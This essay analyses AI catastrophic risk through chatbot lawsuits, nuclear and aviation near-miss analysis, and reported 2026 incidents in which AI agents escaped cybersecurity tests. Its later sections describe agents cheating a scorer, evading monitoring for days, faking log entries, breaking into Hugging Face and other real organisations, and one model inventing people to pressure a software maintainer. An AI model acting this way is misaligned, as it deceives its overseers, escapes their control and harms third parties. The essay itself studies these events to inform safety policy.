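Weil's version of punitive damages would change the lower half of the table, because a jury would have to estimate the catastrophic risk. Under present law, a judge has little reason to give a grieving family access to a company's documents about pathogens.

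### What the social media cases brought out

The suits over teenagers' use of social media have gone much further. By 1 April 2026, the main federal proceeding alone included 2,634 of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* (2026). Hundreds more are before Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles. She held that Section 230 protects a platform's decision to show certain content, but that a company can still be liable for the platform's design, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025). The chatbot plaintiffs are copying that distinction when they challenge the chatbots' memory and flattery instead of any single reply.

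Discovery in these cases produced documents much like those in the Minnesota archive. In November 2025 Reuters reported on a court filing about a 2020 study by Meta and the survey company Nielsen, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the filing, Meta then ended the work without publishing it, and an employee worried that this would look like the tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Even so, discovery gave the plaintiffs an experiment on whether using Facebook can harm mental health, which individual families could never have run themselves.

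Lawyers have again fought over privilege. The plaintiffs' lawyers complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" at Meta and pointed to company hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation for attorney-client privilege. The hats prove little about any one document. Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reported that a federal judge ordered Meta to look again at 300 documents it was withholding. That is few enough to check, whereas Minnesota's special master had faced about 150,000.

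Kuhl sent three cases to trial, and in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young user with their products. The same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in the state's child safety case. Psychiatric Times' *New Addiction Lawsuits May Be Best Bet to Tame Big AI* treats the verdicts as a sign of how juries may react to AI companies. That may be right, but TikTok settled just before the Los Angeles trial, and companies with more damaging internal documents have more reason to settle. By the time state attorneys general settled with Meta in August 2026, two trials and several unsealed filings had made much of the evidence public.

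The pace is less encouraging. A court combined the federal social media cases in 2022, and the filing about the Nielsen study became public three years later. If the ChatGPT cases move at the same speed, comparable documents will become public in about 2029, five years after the release of GPT-4o, and will describe decisions about a model that OpenAI replaced long before.

### Settlement and bankruptcy

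A settlement can keep a company's internal documents out of public view. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google began settling five suits over users' deaths, according to AI CERTs, and did not disclose the terms. They avoided a trial at which Garcia's lawyers could have shown internal papers to a jury. Minnesota had insisted on publication as part of its settlement, but a bereaved family may need the money and may not want a child's private conversations in a public archive.

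Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reported Character.AI's bankruptcy filing, which the company announced on 12 October. A US bankruptcy automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company, including discovery, and people with claims wait alongside its other creditors. The bankruptcy court can also allow the company to sell its records. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

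In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI announced that the buyer would get its user data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. That protects children's privacy, but the most important evidence about harm to children is in those accounts. Unless someone preserves them under a court order, future plaintiffs and researchers may never see them. Google is still solvent, so a plaintiff with a claim against it could seek its files on Character.AI, though those files would contain less about what happened on the app.

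The price also bears on Shavell's problem. A company once worth more than $1 billion but now priced at $32 million could not pay even a tenth of what the New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay.

### Carelessness with users and the risk of catastrophe

These lawsuits concern individual deaths and illnesses. They would matter for catastrophic risk if the same people, under the same pressures, decided how much testing was enough for both kinds of danger.

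The release of GPT-4o in May 2024 gives some support to that idea. The Raines allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week so that it could launch a day before a Google event. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that staff felt pressed to hurry through a new set of tests meant to prevent catastrophic harm, which also took about a week. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that a week was enough to finish the tests but was not the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners. If both accounts are right, one decision about a launch date rushed the testing for both suicide risk and catastrophic risk, and a lawyer seeking documents about the first would also find documents about the second.

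The handling of warnings is another shared process. The staff who decide whether to call the police about a user planning a school shooting may also have to decide about a user planning a biological attack. Bloomberg Law reports on a suit against Google in which a man's family alleges that the company's chatbot Gemini led him to prepare a mass attack in Miami, which never took place, before he killed himself. What Google's staff knew, and when, would be useful evidence of how the company would handle warnings of far larger attacks.

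The training methods overlap as well. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, and that it released the update anyway because its measurements and users' reactions looked good. The model had learned behaviour its makers did not intend, and the tests did not catch it. People who worry about loss of control fear the same failure in a more capable system.

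There are good reasons to doubt how much the chatbot cases show about catastrophic risk, since a company can handle one danger badly and another well, especially if its managers fear the second more. Harm to a lonely teenager builds up over months of conversation, and OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. Tests for biological misuse measure whether a model can give a dangerous person knowledge that would be hard to get elsewhere. OpenAI gives that work to a separate team under its own written framework. In 2024 the framework also covered persuasion, the category closest to the chatbot cases, and GPT-4o scored "medium" on it and "low" on the other three categories. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025.

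The chatbot suits are also a poor guide to which companies are dangerous. Character.AI ran a companion app and was not a frontier developer. The coordinated cases name OpenAI and Microsoft as defendants, but not Anthropic. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs in San Francisco, however, also cite incidents involving Anthropic's models, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. A company with few vulnerable users could face no injury suits and still build an AI system that escapes its control.

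The disagreement is about whether developers that rush their catastrophic-risk tests are also more likely to rush their consumer tests. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer rushes its catastrophic-risk tests, and that evidence of rushed consumer testing would turn up at 80% of developers that do this and 40% of those that don't. Finding such evidence raises the outsider's estimate to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28), or about 46%. If every developer rushes its consumer tests, the evidence is equally common in both groups and the estimate stays at 30%. Documents from one company cannot show which case is closer to the truth, so documents from several developers would be much more useful than more documents from OpenAI.

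Similarly, a plaintiff generally can't argue in court that a company was careless this time because it was careless before, but US federal courts do admit evidence of an organisation's routine practice to show that it acted the same way on a particular occasion. After a catastrophe, proof that OpenAI had neglected suicidal users might therefore be inadmissible, while proof that it routinely shortened all its safety tests to meet launch dates could be admitted.

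Such proof would have to come from a case whose claims cover both subjects. The private chatbot suits don't, but Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa's attorney general has combined claims about harm to children with a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

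## How nuclear power and aviation learn from accidents that did not happen

The chatbot lawsuits involve victims, but no AI catastrophe has happened yet, and a developer could cite that clean record as evidence that its models are safe. The nuclear and aviation industries have long had to decide how strong such evidence is, because their worst accidents are too rare for a count of them to be a good measure of safety. Their engineers also study near misses, events that could have become accidents but did little or no harm.

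### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company has released several AI models and none has caused a catastrophe. If every release carries the same chance p of causing one, the chance of n clean releases in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would make the clean run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

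p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After five releases without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the risk per release is about 45%, because a company running that risk would still get through five releases one time in twenty. After 100 such releases, the bound falls to 3%. For a large number of releases n, it is close to 3/n, so showing that a risk is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a catastrophe. The true risk may be far lower than the bound, but the record alone can't show that.

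The formula assumes that the trials are independent and the risk never changes. Developers build each model to be more capable than the last, so five safe releases may be weak evidence that the sixth will be safe. Reactors fit these assumptions better, because the same machine runs for decades. Even so, 400 years of reactor operation without a severe accident would show only that the risk was below about 0.75% a year for each reactor. In a country with 100 reactors, a risk at that limit would mean about three severe accidents every four years.

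### How the NRC scores a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learns from near misses by looking at how many safeguards failed in each one and how many were left. A review committee recommended in 1978 that it analyse operating problems in this way. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and that summer the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. A precursor is a near miss in which some of the steps that lead to core damage took place.

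The programme relies on reports that plant operators must file whenever a safety function fails or degrades. This duty is much broader than the one US state laws place on AI developers. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, calls compliance "virtually absolute", because NRC inspectors work at every plant and the penalties for hiding an event are severe.

Analysts score an event with an event tree, a diagram that starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works or fails. Every path ends with either a safe reactor or a damaged core. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, and the probability of core damage is the sum of the probabilities of the paths that end in damage. For a near miss, analysts give whatever failed a failure probability of 1 and leave the other safeguards at their usual failure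 probabilities. The result is the conditional probability of core damage, given what went wrong.

Suppose a nuclear plant loses its connection to the power grid. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails 2% of the time. If both fail, there is a 10% chance that the operators can't restore power before the core overheats. The probability of core damage is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 4 in 100,000. If one generator has already failed, the probability is 1 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 2 in 1,000, fifty times as high. The calculation assumes that the generators fail independently, but contaminated fuel, for example, could stop both.

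The figures are invented, but something similar happened at the Catawba plant in South Carolina in February 1996. A transformer fault during a storm cut the plant off from the grid, and for nearly two and a half hours a faulty breaker kept one generator from supplying its safety equipment. The NRC also put the risk from that event at 2 in 1,000.

In other cases there is no incident, but an inspection finds that a standby pump has been out of action for months. Analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. They also look for overlapping outages, such as one generator being broken during the five days the other was down for maintenance. Under the thresholds in NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event generally counts as a precursor at a probability of one in a million or more, and as a significant precursor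 at one in 1,000 or more. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

### Adding up the near misses

The NRC combines a year's precursors into an index:

index = sum of the precursors' probabilities / reactor-years of operation

Suppose 400 reactor-years produce no accidents but three precursors, whose probabilities of leading to an accident were 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.0001. Dividing their sum, 0.0012, by 400 gives a risk of 3 in a million per reactor-year. From the accident-free record alone, we could conclude only that the risk was below 7,500 in a million. The much lower estimate relies on an event tree, which models how the safeguards work and how often each one fails, so errors in the tree would carry over into the estimate.

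For the programme's first report, analysts examined about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. Sattison gives the resulting estimate as 2.3 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, whereas a major government study in 1975 had estimated roughly one per 20,000. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was lower, at 0.16 per 1,000, which Sattison attributes partly to safety improvements. Sattison also warns against reading a trend into the programme's reports, because the methods and the criteria for choosing events kept changing.

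*Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives* (Travers, 1998) gives an average index of 13 in a million for 1992 to 1997, compared with an average of 62 in a million in the plants' own risk studies. Travers, then the NRC's senior staff official, thought the two were broadly consistent but did not treat the index as confirming the studies, because it leaves out some accident scenarios and can count the same risk twice. The index is also volatile. It fell from 30 in a million in 1994 to 0.6 in a million in 1997.

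The table gives five of the significant precursors on the NRC's list.

| Plant and date | What happened | Estimated probability of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, Alabama, March 1975 | An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that knocked out one reactor's emergency cooling | 40% |
| Davis-Besse, Ohio, September 1977 | A relief valve stuck open | 0.1% |
| Rancho Seco, California, March 1978 | Faulty instruments hid the loss of water in a steam generator | 30% |
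| Catawba, South Carolina, February 1996 | The plant lost grid power and, for a time, the use of one emergency generator | 0.2% |
| Davis-Besse, Ohio, February 2002 | Corrosion had damaged the lid of the reactor vessel, and emergency cooling had other faults | 0.6% |

The list has no entry after 2002. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts ten precursors in 2024 and 74 over the ten years to 2024, the lowest ten-year total in the programme's history. Two of the 74 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. No event at a commercial plant in fiscal 2025 was serious enough to report to Congress as an abnormal occurrence, according to the Federal Register (2026).

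The 2002 event also shows that a company can face penalties for hiding a danger before it hurts anyone. Leaking acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel at Davis-Besse, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water. The operator, a subsidiary of FirstEnergy, paid the NRC a $5.45 million fine in 2005. In 2006 it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements its employees made to the NRC while trying to keep the plant running. Prosecutors could act without an injured person because the company already had a legal duty to tell its regulator the truth.

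### The warning from Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse had also produced a warning 25 years earlier. On 24 September 1977 the reactor was six months old and running at 9% power when a false signal cut off the water to one of its steam generators. Pressure rose in the cooling system, and a relief valve opened and closed nine times before sticking open and letting cooling water escape. According to the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, about 25 minutes passed before an operator noticed the open valve and stopped the leak by closing another one. The operators had also interfered with the emergency cooling pumps, apparently because a gauge showed the water level rising in one part of the system even though the pressure was falling.

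Eighteen months later, the operators at Three Mile Island faced the same kind of stuck valve and the same misleading gauge, in a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. They cut back the emergency cooling, and more than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak. Their reactor was close to full power, and about half of its core melted. Mike Derivan was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event. An editor's introduction to his *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* describes the two events as starting almost identically.

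Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned that operators needed clearer instructions for this situation, but the warning got lost inside the company. The company had not told its customers that relief valves of this type had already stuck open nine times at its plants. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had both disregarded earlier warnings.

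A better scoring system might not have been enough. The NRC later estimated the probability of core damage in the 1977 Davis-Besse event at one in 1,000, which barely qualifies it as a significant precursor. Its estimate for Rancho Seco was 300 times as high. An official reviewing the events in order of probability, highest first, would have reached Davis-Besse late, although it most closely resembled the coming accident.

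### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In October 1974 the crew of a United Airlines flight approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United told its own pilots about the near miss, but there was no system for telling other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

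The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started an incident reporting programme in May 1975. But a pilot who reports descending too early may be admitting to breaking a rule, and the FAA can suspend pilots' licences. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, the FAA asked the space agency NASA to take over the reports because NASA had no power to regulate or punish anyone. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The FAA still pays for it, and NASA runs it.

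NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the limited immunity that the FAA offers people who report. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no FAA finding of a violation in the previous five years, and must prove that the report went to NASA within ten days.

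Two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter for details. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name on it as proof of filing, and later destroys the original report. It adds some reports, without names, to a public database. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* argues that people who trust this protection will explain why they made a mistake, something instruments cannot record.

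NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month in its early days and about 8,800 a month in 2023, or 106,087 for the year. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says the system now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. Because people choose whether to report, the count is a poor measure of danger. It fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and it could also rise because more people have heard of the system.

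NASA cannot correct hazards itself, so it has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that can, such as the FAA, manufacturers and airports. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge an X painted on pavement that pilots could mistake for a taxiway in bad weather.

Confidentiality makes it harder to hold a company to account. Minnesota's lawyers could use old tobacco memos because the companies had kept them, with names and dates. NASA deliberately keeps no such record, so a lawyer for crash victims could not obtain the original reports from it. Nuclear operators, by contrast, must report, and the NRC publishes its analyses under each plant's name. An industry can have both confidential and public reporting, as long as protecting the pilot who reports a mistake does not also excuse the airline from its own duties.

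### Damaged seals on the space shuttle

The people in charge of NASA's space shuttle programme knew about its near misses and kept flying. The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the two rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had been finding damaged O-rings in used boosters since the second shuttle flight, in 1981. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, warned managers in a memo that a failed joint could kill people.

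The design did not allow for any damage to the O-rings. But each shuttle that came back with damaged ones made the damage seem more acceptable, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the normalisation of deviance. Because the gas had burned only a third of the way through the O-ring's radius, NASA managers claimed a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, replied that surviving the first shot in Russian roulette is little comfort for the next.

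Shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the zero-event formula, that record could not rule out a 12% risk per flight, even if every flight carried the same risk. Feynman reported that NASA managers put the risk at about one in 100,000.

The risk also varied between launches. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised waiting for warmer weather, but their managers overruled them after pressure from NASA. The discussion concentrated on the seven flights with damaged O-rings in these joints, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather. Including the flights without damage would have made the pattern much clearer. Damage had occurred on all four flights with joints below 18°C, but on only 3 of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters engineers could examine. Three statisticians later used these records to estimate that a launch at about freezing point carried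 at least a 13% risk of catastrophic joint failure.

### Does preventing small accidents prevent large ones?

Safety managers often assume that small accidents predict large ones. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and proposed in 1931 that for every accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. If the ratio were fixed, a company could estimate its risk of disaster by counting trivial incidents, and reduce that risk by preventing them.

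Critics have attacked both the evidence and the inference. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, could not find Heinrich's original records and pointed out that Heinrich described the figures differently in successive editions of his book. In 1969 another insurance researcher, Frank Bird, analysed 1.75 million accident reports and found about ten minor injuries for every serious one, roughly a third of Heinrich's figure. The ratio also depends on the hazard. Kitchen knives, for example, cause far more minor injuries per death than high-voltage cables do.

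In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel found that BP had wrongly taken its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from explosions, though preventing falls and cuts does little to stop a tower from overfilling with fuel.

Precursor analysis avoids part of this problem by weighting each event by how close it came to a particular accident. In Hunter's figures, the number of precursors is a poor measure of the risk, because two events outweighed the other 72 combined. Any count of the incidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026 could be misleading for the same reason. Weil's punitive damages formula weights injuries in a similar way to precursor analysis.

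### Accidents missing from the event tree

Analysts can weight a near miss only if they know which accident it might have led to. Sattison writes that any precursor programme therefore requires an industry to understand its risks well enough to be confident it has identified the possible accident sequences. Even nuclear power has met this condition only partly. The 1990 report identified 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that analysts could not practically score. Travers found that about 15% of the precursors from 1994 to 1996 involved conditions that the plants' own risk studies had not specifically included. The event with the highest score on the NRC's list is the fire at Browns Ferry, yet in 2024 most of the NRC's plant models still left out fires inside the plant, so analysts have to assess that risk separately, often without an exact figure.

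Faults can also remain hidden for years while a plant's record looks clean. Of the 90 precursors from 2009 to 2018 that involved broken or degraded equipment, 23 had existed for at least a decade and nine dated from the plant's construction, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019).

An event tree for an AI catastrophe would need the same parts. Suppose an AI agent leaves its test environment, and only three safeguards can then prevent a disaster: monitoring that detects it, staff who shut it down, and outside defences that limit the damage. If each safeguard fails 1% of the time, the conditional probability of disaster is one in a million. If each fails half the time, it is 12.5%, or 125,000 times as high. Nuclear engineers can narrow such a range by starting a generator hundreds of times and counting the failures.

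Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. An AI system capable of evading its monitors might also be better at resisting a shutdown, whereas a broken generator does not make a nuclear plant's operators slower. The later safeguards would then be more likely to fail than separate tests of each one suggested.

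## The near misses AI developers have disclosed

An AI agent that leaves its test environment would still have to get past monitoring, a shutdown by staff and the defences of outside systems before it could cause a disaster. In July 2026 agents at OpenAI went unnoticed by the company's monitoring for eleven days, and some got through the defences of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Within two weeks of OpenAI's admission, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed incidents of their own.

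### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. Each agent had its own virtual computer without internet access. OpenAI ran the models without the safeguards it puts on its public products, to see what the models could do.

Three outside researchers examined the records on OpenAI's premises over six days. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and one works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which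 OpenAI sells to the public.

Many ExploitGym problems have no known solution. Agents stuck on them soon worked out how to produce the expected answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automatic scorer to catch them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. The attack was pointless because, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, the company's scorer never checked how an agent had found the answer.

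Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which blamed an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe much of what happened at OpenAI.

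| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board | Staff on call let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic crashed the shared service | The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service |
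| 8 July | Tests resumed, and agents got back online and set up a new board | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 17 July | The news of the break-in was a day old | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged odd use of credentials inside OpenAI's own network | Staff began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | Investigators linked the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public |

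In its first statement, OpenAI called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. By the end of July, the company had disclosed that the agents reached more outside services than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). The warning signs from May and June became public in August.

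The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories. They also got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of another service. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the models it offers the public. Inside OpenAI, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring. These breaches were serious for the companies, but the harm was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

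A warning got lost inside Babcock & Wilcox before the Three Mile Island accident, and something similar happened here. OpenAI conceded that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. It had software that flags trouble in agents' written reasoning, but had not run it on these tests. When OpenAI later ran the current version on the records, it found that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Hindsight tests like this make the software look better than it was, because OpenAI had improved it using what the investigation found.

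The outside review also had limits. OpenAI chose the dates and could redact non-public information, although the researchers reported no important redactions beyond those they noted. The researchers had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse it. About 7% of the agents' logs contained false entries that the agents had created while testing ways to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious false entries, but could not rule out subtler ones.

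### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to start checking its own security tests on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, reported that in six of 141,006 test runs, models had got into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left the connection open.

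In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. The model identified the company as real but continued. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model got into a third organisation and stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

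The first search missed a case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic discovered it in August after coming across more tests with internet access. The company then searched about 481 million records of model activity and reported in September that it had found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, which is how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. It based that view on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated. By September it had rerun parts of the tests with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the setting was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the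 model was reckless and had read the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The revision deserves some weight because the earlier explanation was more favorable to the company.

### The UK institute's test

UK AISI deliberately left the internet connection on while it compared seven models on simulated networks, with some developers' safety filters disabled, to find out what a capable attacker could do with the models. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the tests within an hour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August found that agents in 10 of the 122 runs had taken 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

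In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being careful. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the institute had scanned about 40,000 older test records for similar behaviour.

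Two further studies came out on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) explained that this matters outside tests because models increasingly carry out long tasks without human supervision. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the nine original runs separately and acknowledged that they had affected real people and organisations.

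### Public collections of AI incidents

State laws now require developers to report some safety incidents to officials, but most of the detail above came from the organisations themselves. Two public collections try to record AI incidents from outside those organisations. Anyone can submit a case of harm or near harm to the AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Its editors check each case and link it to published accounts, mostly news stories. The database passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents for 2024, up 56% from 2023.

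The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software scans news articles, groups those about the same event, and classes the event as an incident if it caused harm or a hazard if it could plausibly have done so. The hazard category is the closest thing AI has to a public register of near misses. METR keeps a narrower list of 44 cases in which large companies' agents escaped from tests, faked results or did something their users had not wanted, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

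A collection of incidents built from news reports can include only what journalists learn about. Nobody outside Anthropic could have reported its January incident before August, because Anthropic did not find it until then. A user who gets bad advice from a chatbot can call a newspaper, but a model that misbehaves in a test before its release has no users to report it. Press coverage also favours well-known companies and stories in English. When Anthropic searched its files, four incidents became public within six weeks, so a count by publication date would show a sudden increase caused by the search, not by any change in the models.

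The collections also give each event equal weight, unlike the NRC's precursor scores. The break-in at Hugging Face and a single fake video each count as one entry.

### Scoring the Hugging Face incident

If monitoring, shutdown and outside defences each fail 1% of the time, the event tree gives an escaped agent a one in a million chance of causing a disaster. With monitoring already down, the chance rises to 1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The NRC would count such an event as a precursor, though not a significant one. But if the other two safeguards each fail half the time, the chance rises to 25%.

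The July events hardly narrow that range. Staff shut the tests down once they understood the alert, but by the formula for a clean record, one success in one trial can't rule out a 95% failure rate. Hugging Face's defences are harder to classify as a success or a failure, because the company caught the intruders only after they had spread widely.

A reactor's event tree also has a known end. If cooling fails, the fuel keeps producing heat and eventually melts, whatever anyone intends. There is no agreed sequence of steps from stolen credentials to 50 deaths. The agents would need a reason to target something that people's lives depend on, such as a hospital's systems, and they would have to reach it and do damage that nobody could reverse in time. In July they were trying to fool a scorer. The most important probability for the tree is how likely they were to do worse in other circumstances.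 Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover that question.

The frequency of such events is also hard to work out. NRC analysts divide by reactor-years, but no one publishes the number of comparable AI tests. Anthropic's incidents come to about one in 23,500 of the runs in its first search, or one in 69 million of those in its second, which included much activity unlike these tests. UK AISI's rate for Mythos 5 was about one run in five. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers made up between 1% and 7% of them. These were not 700 independent events, because over 90% of the agents using the message board during the attack joined in, often soon after reading about it there.

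By late August, Axios had identified three developers that had disclosed such break-ins: OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Other developers may have had no incidents, may not have looked for them, or may have kept quiet about them, and outsiders can't tell which. Anthropic had urged other laboratories to search their records too. A company's silence is weak evidence that it has had no incidents, because until 23 July Anthropic itself would have said in good faith that it had had none.

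Even good estimates would soon be out of date. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in tests like July's, so the old failure rate for that safeguard no longer applies. These changes are improvements, but they mean that no system stays the same long enough to build up a record over decades, as a reactor does.

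### A warning, or a badly secured test?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about what capable agents can do without proper safeguards. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three outside investigators called it a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. The investigator argues that the models deceived people, concealed what they were doing and kept going after recognising that their actions were out of bounds. They add that a more capable model behaving the same way could escape human control altogether.

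Others put more of the blame on the people running the tests. In WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the researcher Shea-Blymyer compared OpenAI's set-up to telling a student to show how bad a person they could be, then locking the door and leaving for the weekend. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The most dismissive explanation, which appears in the legal news service Out-Law, is that the incidents were a stunt to advertise powerful products. That doesn't fit the facts well, since Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew it was involved, and OpenAI then paused some training and delayed a model.

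Poor security explains much of how the agents got online. UK AISI gave its agents internet access, and Anthropic's partner left access open by mistake. Poor security explains less at OpenAI, where the agents had to break through barriers the company had tested, and it doesn't explain why the models attacked real organisations once they were online. UK AISI had misconfigured some of its tasks so that they appeared to have no permitted solution, which may have encouraged agents to look elsewhere. But Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in runs where it could have solved the task as intended.

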